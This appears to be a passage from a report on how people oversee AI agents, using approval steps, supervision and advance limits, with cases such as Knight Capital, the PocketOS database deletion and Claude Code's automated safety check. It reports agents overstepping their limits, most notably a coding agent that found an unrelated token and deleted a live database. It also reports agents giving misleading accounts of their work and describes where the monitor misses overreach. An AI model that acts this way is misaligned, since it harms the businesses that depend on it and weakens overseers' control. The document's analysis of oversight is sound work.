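The two-person rule can greatly reduce wrong confirmations if the two people judge separately. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, together they confirm one in twenty-five. But two people who look at the same blurry image with the same software suggestion beside it will probably make many of the same mistakes. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A false match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum can deprive someone of their liberty, yet the rule does not apply in those areas if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

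None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.
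- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (Annex I), such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** at the latest for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules started to apply.

Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a developer that sells a credit-scoring system before December 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting Article 14. For some of the regulated products, the Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where other EU law protects people at least as well.

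### How to build an approval step

A legal duty to involve a person leaves most of the design open, and a careless design can waste the approver's time.

The retailer first has to decide what the approver sees. According to Mitchell and colleagues in the 2026 paper, following an agent properly can mean reading its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the data it passed to them and its exchanges with other programs. Nobody can read all that for each refund. A short summary by the agent is easier to read but less reliable, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of why they acted or leave out failures. The approval screen should therefore take its facts from the order and payment records: what the customer bought, whether the warehouse received it back, how much would be paid and to which account. The agent's recommendation can appear underneath. People are more likely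 to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own, so for the largest refunds the clerk could enter a figure before seeing the recommendation.

The next choice is who may approve an action. The approver needs enough knowledge to judge the case and enough authority to refuse it without getting into trouble for slowing down the queue. A clerk might approve refunds up to $1,000 and a manager anything above that. The agent must not be able to approve its own request, so the payment system, rather than the agent, has to check for the approval.

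*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for scientists who share large computers. Coding agents can write and launch computations, and controls let the user approve actions that change the system's state. Each session gets a new credential in the user's name. Every job the agent submits carries that identity and stays within what the user is allowed to do. The case studies show that these mechanisms work as designed, but the studies are observational and don't measure how much effort the system saves.

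A refund record should include the clerk's name, the time, the exact action, the evidence on the screen, the agent's recommendation, and the clerk's reason for any disagreement. An investigator can then tell whether the clerk ignored a missing return or never had that information. The approval should cover only the action on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the bank account afterwards, it has to request approval again.

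A refusal has to stop the payment and anything equivalent to it. Otherwise an agent trying to satisfy the customer may split the refund into two of $2,500. The customer should get a reason and a way to object, and the objection should go to a person.

It is harder to decide what should happen when the approver doesn't respond. An irreversible payment should not go through without an answer, since automatic approval after a time limit would let through most refunds on the busiest days, when mistakes are most likely. But an honest customer shouldn't lose a refund because a clerk is on holiday, so the request can go to a second approver after a few hours, with the payment held in the meantime.

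### Which refunds need approval

A review pays for itself if it prevents more loss than it costs. With a reviewer who is equally likely to catch any error, the catch rate needed to break even is

catch rate = cost of the reviews ÷ losses among the requests reviewed

Reviewing all 1,000 refund requests costs $2,000, and the errors total $5,950, so the reviewer has to catch more than about 34% of the errors for review to save more than it costs. Reviewing only the 50 largest requests costs $100. If these include the $5,000 error and the other 49 are correct, the reviewer needs only a greater than 2% chance of catching that error.

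| Catch rate | Daily gain from reviewing all 1,000 | Daily gain from reviewing the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | –$1,881 | $0 |
| 10% | –$1,405 | $400 |
| 34% | $23 | $1,600 |
| 80% | $2,760 | $3,900 |
| 100% | $3,950 | $4,900 |

Reviewing every request is worse than reviewing only the 50 large ones, even with a perfect reviewer, because the 950 smaller requests cost $1,900 to review and contain only $950 of errors. Some of that money would be better spent on more time for the large requests. At $20 each instead of $2, the 50 reviews would cost $1,000 and break even at a catch rate of 20%. A clerk with ten times as long for each case should have a better chance of reaching that rate.

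The result depends on how often large errors occur. Suppose the $5,000 mistake happens on one day in ten instead of every day. The average daily loss falls to $1,450, and reviewing everything would cost more than it saves even if it caught every error. Reviewing only the 50 largest still breaks even at a 20% catch rate. A retailer that doesn't know how common its large errors are could start with selective review to find out.

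Payment size works as a criterion here because the worst error is also a large payment, but it may be a bad guide in other work. Deleting a backup can cost nothing on the day and ruin the company a month later, so it also matters whether an action can be undone. Reviewing a random sample of the smaller refunds would help reveal problems that the threshold misses. A sample of twenty a day would cost $1,200 to review over a 30-day month and include about 12 errors at the current rate. Finding 40 errors in a month would be a clear warning.

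This calculation also counts only the retailer's money. If the agent wrongly declines a refund, the customer bears the loss and the retailer may appear to gain. That is a good reason to let customers reach a person even when, by this calculation, reviewing their requests costs more than it saves.

### Speed and volume

Critics object that software now acts too fast and too often for people to approve what it does. For the refund agent, volume alone doesn't change the break-even point. If requests and errors both rise a hundredfold, reviewing everything costs $200,000 a day against losses of $595,000, and the reviewers still need to catch about 34% of the errors to break even. But the retailer would need a hundred times as many reviewers, and all the customers would still have to wait.

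The number of steps matters more. If handling one refund takes five separate actions and each needs its own $2 approval, full review costs $10,000 a day, which is more than it would save even if the reviewers caught every error. The approvers' attention suffers too. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for the unthinking approvals that Feng and colleagues warn about. They connect it with a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when the machines fail.

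Supporters of approval can reply that these are objections to approving everything. A clerk who reviews 50 refunds a day has almost ten minutes for each, compared with 29 seconds if there are 1,000. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep the human involved. They want developers to add pauses at well-chosen points, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills.

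I find the selective version much more convincing than the universal one, but it requires somebody to know in advance which actions matter.

Besides split refunds, a threshold can miss combinations of different actions. An agent might change a customer's address, send a replacement there and then refund the original order, with each step below the threshold for review. The retailer can reduce this problem by applying the threshold to the total value one customer receives over a month, although a fraudster with several accounts would still avoid review.

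Requiring approval only for consequential actions doesn't help when the delay itself is dangerous. If an agent guarding a payment system must wait ten minutes for permission to block a stolen card, the thief can use the card in the meantime.

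## The position that a person should supervise and step in when needed

Under supervision, the agent that guards a payment system can block a suspicious card at once, and a person reviews the case afterwards. If the agent blocks an honest customer's card by mistake, the customer may wait only a few minutes for it to work again. Supporters of supervision want most delegated work to run this way. The software works at its own speed, and the overseer checks whatever looks unusual instead of reading hundreds of correct refunds.

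An overseer who watches the whole flow can also notice problems that an approver would miss. For example, the fifty $100 refunds that fall below an approval threshold stand out on a chart of refunds per customer. By then some of the money is gone, so supervision works best when errors build up gradually or the company can undo them.

### Supervisory control

Engineers developed the idea for machines such as undersea vehicles, aircraft and power plants. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the term "supervisory control" by analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. If a computer takes the place of the staff, the supervisor's work follows a cycle of five steps. For the refund agent, they might be:

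1. Planning: the overseer decides which kinds of refund the agent should handle.
2. Instructing: she gives it the refund policy and switches it on.
3. Monitoring: she watches the day's totals and makes small adjustments, such as lowering what it may pay for late returns.
4. Intervening: she halts the agent when refunds suddenly double, and deals with the affected customers herself.
5. Learning: she works out what went wrong and changes the plan.

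No supervisor can follow everything in a complex system. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want the system to give her only the information she needs for a decision, in a form she can easily understand. It should also alert her to failures and suggest what she could do about them, and a scrolling log of 1,000 refunds does none of these things.

How often a supervisor steps in also depends on how reliable she thinks the system is, which may differ from how reliable it really is. If she trusts it too little, she checks everything and may end up doing the job herself, and if she trusts it too much, she hardly ever steps in.

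A job can also be automated in some parts and not in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages of a task, each of which can have its own level of automation. A retailer might choose these:

| Stage | What the refund agent does | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Fetches the order, the return record and any photographs | Full |
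| Analysing it | Compares the case with the refund policy | Full, but the overseer can see the evidence |
| Choosing an action | Sets the amount | Full up to $500; above that, the agent only recommends |
| Carrying it out | Sends the payment | Automatic after an hour, during which the overseer can cancel |

The last row shows how close approval and supervision can be. They are adjacent levels on Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale. At the first, the computer acts if a person agrees, and at the next, it acts unless a person objects within a set time. The overseer may see the same screen in both cases, but if she doesn't respond, the computer acts only at the second of these levels.

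### When the software should ask

The retailer can let these levels vary. Under adjustable autonomy, control moves between the software and a person as circumstances change, so there must be a way to determine when the software hands a decision back.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule for this in the late 1990s. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that reads an email its user has opened and estimates the probability p that the user wants to schedule something. It can then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. The expected utility of acting is

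p × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

The program calculates the same sum for asking and for doing nothing, and picks whichever option comes out highest.

Suppose the refund agent applies this rule to a $50 request, where p is the probability that the customer is owed the money. Paying by mistake costs $50, and refusing by mistake costs $100 in lost business. If the agent can't ask anyone, its expected loss is $50 × (1 − p) if it pays and $100 × p if it refuses, so it should pay whenever p is above one third.

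If the agent can ask a clerk who is always right, at a cost of $2, it should refuse on its own only if p is below 2% and pay on its own only if p is above 96%. Otherwise, it should ask. For a $5,000 refund, it would need to be 99.96% sure before paying without asking.

The thresholds depend on how much an interruption costs and how careful the clerk is. If the clerk is busy with something urgent and an interruption costs $10, the agent should pay the $50 without asking once p exceeds 80%. If a careless clerk stops only half of the mistaken payments and never blocks a correct one, asking at a cost of $2 stops being worthwhile above 92% instead of 96%.

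The rule is weak because it relies on the agent's own estimate of p. An agent that misreads a bulk order may assign a 99.99% probability to the customer being owed $5,000, and under this rule it pays without asking. The overseer sees only the cases that the agent flags as uncertain, so she would have to find its confident mistakes by sampling the others.

### When nobody answers

If a LookOut user ignores the question, the program apologises and disappears, which does little harm because the user can still open the calendar by hand. An unanswered question is a much bigger problem when other people are waiting for the decision.

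*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California used their system, Electric Elves. It gave each member an assistant program called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday learned from past choices what its user would want and when the user preferred to decide.

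In the first version, Friday waited indefinitely after handing over a decision. Colleagues turned up to meetings and sat waiting because somebody hadn't told Friday whether they were coming. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes without an answer. This worked better on average but led to some serious failures. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

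In both versions, the handover was a single choice between waiting for the person and acting alone. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a planned sequence, in which Friday may ask the person and wait a limited time for an answer, change the arrangements to allow more time, ask somebody else, and finally decide itself. They compare sequences by the expected quality of the decision, minus penalties for waiting and for any change to the arrangements.

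A simplified example shows why giving the user more time to answer can help so much. Suppose a decision by the user is worth 10 points and Friday's own guess is worth 4. The user has a 50% chance of answering in any five-minute period, and each such period subtracts 4 points if colleagues are waiting in the meeting room. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 2 points, but nobody has to wait in the room.

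| What Friday does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decides at once | 4 |
| Asks and waits until the user answers | 2 |
| Asks, waits five minutes, then decides | 3 |
| Postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, asks, and decides only if there is still no answer | 7.25 |

With these numbers, asking is worse than guessing unless Friday also postpones the meeting. Holding an unanswered refund for a second approver likewise allows more time for a decision.

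A version of Friday that planned this way ran continuously for several months and made many thousands of decisions. Users still wanted some guarantees, so the researchers let them prohibit particular actions or insist on making particular decisions themselves.

The handover also matters for accountability. As Scerri and colleagues point out, an agent that transfers a decision by email may not know whether the user has read it. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that having a person present is not enough, because control is meaningful only if a decision can be traced to somebody who knows about the responsibility and accepts it. An overseer who never opened the message doesn't meet that standard, so the system should require her to accept a case before it records the decision as hers.

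### How people supervise a coding agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports what people do when they can choose between approval and supervision in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

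More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in.

That is a reasonable interpretation, and it counts against the idea that people who stop approving actions have stopped paying attention. But interruptions would probably rise anyway, because users who have switched approvals off can no longer say no when Claude asks and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be giving Claude harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

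The study doesn't measure the quality of supervision because it doesn't count the errors that users caught or missed. If ten turns in a hundred go badly wrong, a user who interrupts nine times may have stopped nine of the bad turns or none. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

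Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This may be true, but the study didn't compare the harm that occurs under approval and under supervision, and Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down. The results also may not carry over to other work, such as paying refunds, where actions can't be tested first. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it.

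Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The increase fits Horvitz's rule if harder tasks make the agent less certain, though the data don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. The figures also describe an older default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on several plans now start in a mode that lets Claude work longer without interruption.

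A second study suggests that the supervisor's expertise matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, novices still achieved verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the task, but an AI model rated both the expertise and the outcome, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

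Expertise here means knowledge of the task. An accountant who has never written code can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules the program has to enforce. By the same logic, the person overseeing a software agent that handles refunds should probably know how customers cheat on returns, even if she knows little about AI.

### Earning and losing autonomy

Claude Code's users gave it more freedom as they gained experience with it. An organisation can do this more systematically by expanding an agent's autonomy based on its record, one type of decision at a time. The refund agent might need approval for every refund at first, be allowed to pay up to $50 without approval after a month of good results, and lose that permission if errors increase.

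In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) argues that software should be judged only by its uncorrected results, because corrected results also depend on the person who corrects them. In his example, an agent gets 67% of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The finished work is then 90% correct, which makes the agent look about 35% better than it is, an effect Azevedo calls "masking".

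Suppose a refund agent decides 90% of cases correctly, and a diligent clerk corrects 80% of its errors. Customers then receive the right decision 98% of the time. If a manager sees the 98%, concludes that the agent no longer needs the clerk, and removes the clerk, errors would rise from 20 to 100 per 1,000 cases.

The retailer can avoid this by recording what the agent proposed before the clerk changed anything. Even that record overstates the agent's accuracy. It shows the 80 errors the clerk corrected but not the 20 she missed, so the agent appears to be right 92% of the time. To find the rest, someone else has to audit a random sample that includes refunds the clerk left alone.

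Azevedo also derives how much work a person must review to reach a given standard:

share to review = (target success rate − agent's success rate) ÷ (agent's error rate × catch rate)

For the agent that is right 90% of the time, a person must review 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80), or about 63%, of refunds to keep 95% correct, and all of them to keep 98% correct. The formula assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the reviewer can't tell in advance where they are. Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, not on a company's live operations.

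In Azevedo's model, the estimate of an agent's competence also drifts back towards a starting level as old evidence loses relevance. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the estimate settles at 67% if the starting level is zero and new evidence arrives five times as fast as old evidence expires. This penalises agents that nobody has checked recently, which seems sensible for software because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight, whereas a clerk's record from last year is still about the same person.

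Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent whose autonomy changes with the user's past approvals and refusals. In their survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that get past review. Hedwig keeps a separate history for each part of a project. After five approved changes to one file, it is less likely to ask about that file again, while three refusals on another file make it more likely to ask. The user can withdraw the agent's freedom in one area without resetting the rest, and some prohibitions apply regardless of the history.

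In a small test with 11 changes to a program and a simulated cautious user, Hedwig asked the user six times and covered all four changes that an AI judge rated as worth asking about. Claude Code, given the user's preferences as written instructions, asked twice and covered two of the four. With a simulated permissive user, Hedwig asked four times when no question was necessary, and Claude Code never asked.

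Hedwig learns mostly from what its overseer allows, although it also takes failed tests into account. This is a weaker basis for autonomy than the uncorrected results Azevedo wants, because approvals are good evidence of what the overseer wants but not of whether the work was right. If a tired programmer approves everything without reading it, Hedwig will learn to ask less often, and the programmer will have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

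When errors are rare, an agent earns autonomy slowly, even with a perfect audit. The retailer needs about 3,000 large refunds in a row without an error to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. At 50 a day, that takes 60 days. It makes sense to withdraw autonomy much faster than the agent can earn it, because a single error may be enough reason to require approval for large refunds again while somebody investigates.

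### How much one person can supervise

Critics of supervision doubt that one person can keep track of so much. Supervisory control has always let one person look after several machines, and its savings depend on this. But Sheridan and Hennessy suggested that putting more systems under one supervisor makes loss of control more likely, unless the lower levels can sensibly interpret the supervisor's general orders for themselves. This was a conjecture, and they gave no safe ratio of systems to supervisors.

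Some simple arithmetic shows why the limit can arrive suddenly. Suppose each agent needs help twice an hour, for five minutes on average. Six agents would fill the overseer's entire hour. Problems don't arrive at regular intervals, however, so queues form well before that. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (requests arrive at random and vary in length), the average wait for her attention is:

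| Agents per overseer | Share of her time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 25 minutes |

The fifth agent adds 15 minutes to everybody's wait. The calculation also assumes that the agents have unrelated problems. If all five use the same order database and it fails, they all need her at once.

The supervisor also has to understand the situation when she steps in. Unlike a clerk who has handled a case from the beginning, she has to reconstruct its history, often while the damage continues. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that complex systems hide much of their activity from the supervisor. This is efficient on normal days but makes failures very hard to diagnose. Long quiet periods also make her attention drift, as happened with the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, and she may gradually lose the skills she needs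 to take over.

Some evidence suggests that people respond faster when they keep part of the job. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation in a task for pilots. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than full automation. The study recommends leaving the final decision with the pilot, so it supports requiring human approval for the most serious actions at least as much as it supports supervision.

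Supporters of supervision reply that these are reasons to design the job better. An employer can measure how long agents wait for help and add overseers before the queue grows. It can have the overseer decide some refunds herself every day, so that she knows what a normal case looks like. It can also slow the software down where speed matters little. If the company sends refunds an hour after the agent decides, few customers will mind, and an overseer who is 25 minutes late can still cancel the payment.

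The hour's delay helps only if something draws her attention to the right payment. For the most dangerous faults, engineers have automatic systems act before the supervisor does. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, extreme abnormalities trigger the emergency systems, and the operators take over from there. A retailer's payment system could similarly stop all refunds once an hour's total reaches twice the normal level, leaving the overseer to find out why. That makes her job much more manageable, but the first protection is then a limit that somebody set in advance.

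## The position that people should set limits in advance and let software enforce them

Supporters of advance limits want people to exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding what the agent may access, how much it may spend and when it must stop. Other software then enforces those decisions, even if nobody is watching. For example, a payment system can stop refunds when they reach twice the normal hourly total. A manager setting that limit has time to look up last year's losses and ask a colleague's opinion, unlike a clerk who has 29 seconds for each request.

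Some figures from Claude Code fit this argument. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people read the plans, but it is weak evidence that they judge plans better, because a plan contains more to disagree with and the figures don't show whether the rejections were right.

The other argument is that software can act faster than people can intervene. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A faulty trading program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, it has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An automatic limit of $10 million would stop it in under two seconds.

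### Five kinds of limit

Narrow permissions restrict what an agent can reach. A refund agent needs to read orders and send money back to the card that paid, but it doesn't need to edit the refund policy or see the payroll. If the payment system rejects refunds to any other card, the money can't go to a stranger's account, whatever the agent tries. People still have to work out what the job requires and help customers whose cards have expired.

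Spending caps limit the size of a loss. A $500 cap on each refund would still let a retailer's faulty agent pay out $500,000 by granting 1,000 requests at the maximum, so the retailer also needs a daily cap. Suppose daily refunds are normally distributed, with a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. A daily cap of $50,000 would cut off honest customers on about eight days a year, and a cap of $55,000 on about one day every two years. The higher cap adds at most $5,000 to the loss on a day when the agent goes wrong, which seems worthwhile. But a person has to choose the cap, raise it after Christmas, and remember to lower it again.

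A company can also make actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted records for a month. As with delayed payments, somebody still has to notice the mistake in time. The company can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

Developers can try a new version of the agent in a test system, often called "staging", that is kept separate from the live one. The test system uses copied orders and a payment system that moves no money. The separation fails if a password stored in the test system also gives access to the live one. People decide when a version is ready for real customers.

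With automatic stops, like the one on hourly refunds, people still have to choose the trigger and decide when to restart. They also have to consider what happens during the stop, since halting refunds annoys customers, but halting an agent that blocks stolen cards lets thieves keep using them.

### The Market Access Rule

In November 2010, the SEC required American brokers to set limits of this kind. Many brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders to an exchange under the broker's own identifier. Under "naked" access, these orders reached the exchange without any prior checks. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know about it until later.

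Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, puts the main control before the trade. A broker with access to an exchange must:

- block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes
- keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, although it may assign some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out
- make sure that its surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades
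- review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

Exclusive control matters because a hedge fund that wants to trade more has a reason to loosen its own limit. The SEC was also concerned that some brokers simply relied on their customers' assurances. Under the rule, software blocks the order, but the broker is responsible for how well the block works.

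The rule lets brokers choose their own limits, so a broker can set one too high to have any effect. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable capital thresholds among the problems at firms. It also warns about temporary changes that nobody reverses and brokers that let a trading venue set their thresholds.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account. The order settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

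To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight needed to add code to its order router, the program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. That code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

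A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When trading began, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

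Several things might have stopped the error or limited the damage:

| Warning or control | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, which mentioned "Power Peg disabled" | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| A cap on the price of orders | It didn't cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated | Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders |
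| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged on busy days |
| Engineers working on the fault | They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too |

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, so this was partly a failure of supervision. They couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, because the account also held positions from other sources.

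Knight's two unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second, though a threshold that low might also have halted Knight's trading on ordinary days, given what else the account held. A stop at $100 million would have acted within about 41 seconds, with 98% of the eventual positions still to come.

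Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification, which stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed.

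The case also supports human approval of the software installation, rather than of the 4 million trades, which nobody could have approved. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. A second technician could have done this by looking at eight servers.

### The PocketOS deletion

Knight's limit had no automatic stop, and PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses, had written rules that nothing enforced. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. Two of the main accounts, from PocketOS's founder and from its data host, Railway, differ on some important details.

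In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging system when a credential didn't match. It searched for another and found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a Railway storage volume that held the live database, apparently to fix the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation.

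The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payments, calendars and emails. Crane published his account that day, before anyone had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

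Crane wrote that he had created the token only to manage web domains, and that every Railway token gave full access. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

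Several limits could have made a difference, and different companies controlled them:

| Limit | Who controlled it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions against destructive commands | PocketOS and Cursor | None. They were in place |
| Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it | PocketOS | The agent couldn't have used that token |
| A token for one project or environment | PocketOS, choosing from Railway's options | Protection only if the token excluded the live system |
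| A token that could change domains and nothing else | Railway, which would have had to offer it | The system would have refused the deletion |
| A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final | Railway | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |

If PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, even a token restricted to that service might still have been able to delete its data. Delaying deletions would have been the most reliable protection because it would have worked whichever token the agent found. At the time, Railway delayed deletions made from its dashboard but not those sent directly by programs. It has since added the delay there too.

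PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere else, and Crane writes that he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. But he couldn't add a delay to Railway's system. A company that deploys an agent can enforce only the limits its suppliers make possible, which complicates the idea that the company should answer for everything the agent does.

Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. The incident supports this conclusion. He also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, so he would keep human approval for the most dangerous actions.

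### Automated checks in Claude Code

Software can easily enforce a fixed limit that depends on a number or an identity. A limit that separates helpful deletions from disastrous ones is much harder to write. An automated check that uses a second AI model to judge each action can handle some of these cases.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check of this kind, which sorts actions as follows:

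| Action or event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, or anything the user has specifically allowed | It goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | It goes ahead, and the user can review the changes later |
| Running commands, fetching web pages, using outside tools, changing files elsewhere or starting another agent | The second model checks it first |
| Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Claude stops and a person takes over the decision |

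After a single block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method. If Claude is running without a user interface and reaches the limit on blocks, the program ends.

The check has two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reviews it with written reasoning. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead the check to a bad decision. The default policy has more than twenty rules for blocking. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, so the check blocks an attempt to delete the shared ones.

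Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but the check then misses more than twice as many overreaching actions. How much risk to accept for fewer interruptions is a human judgement, and Anthropic made it in advance for all its users. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

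In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review of critical systems.

Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026, after tests that included a comparison with human reviewers. The check is now designed to enforce some absolute prohibitions, such as never approving sending code or secrets to an outsider. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The check also examines whether code is going to a public or private place, and whether a command might discard unsaved changes. On a set of artificial attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after these and other improvements.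 That figure isn't comparable with the 17%, which came from real sessions without an attacker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The same announcement contains evidence that people do not always set rules carefully. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. People who are tired of prompts may write a rule just to stop them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions, so the developer's limit overrides the user's.

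A check that reads a command may also have too little information to judge it. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, which saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a second model a summary of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot.

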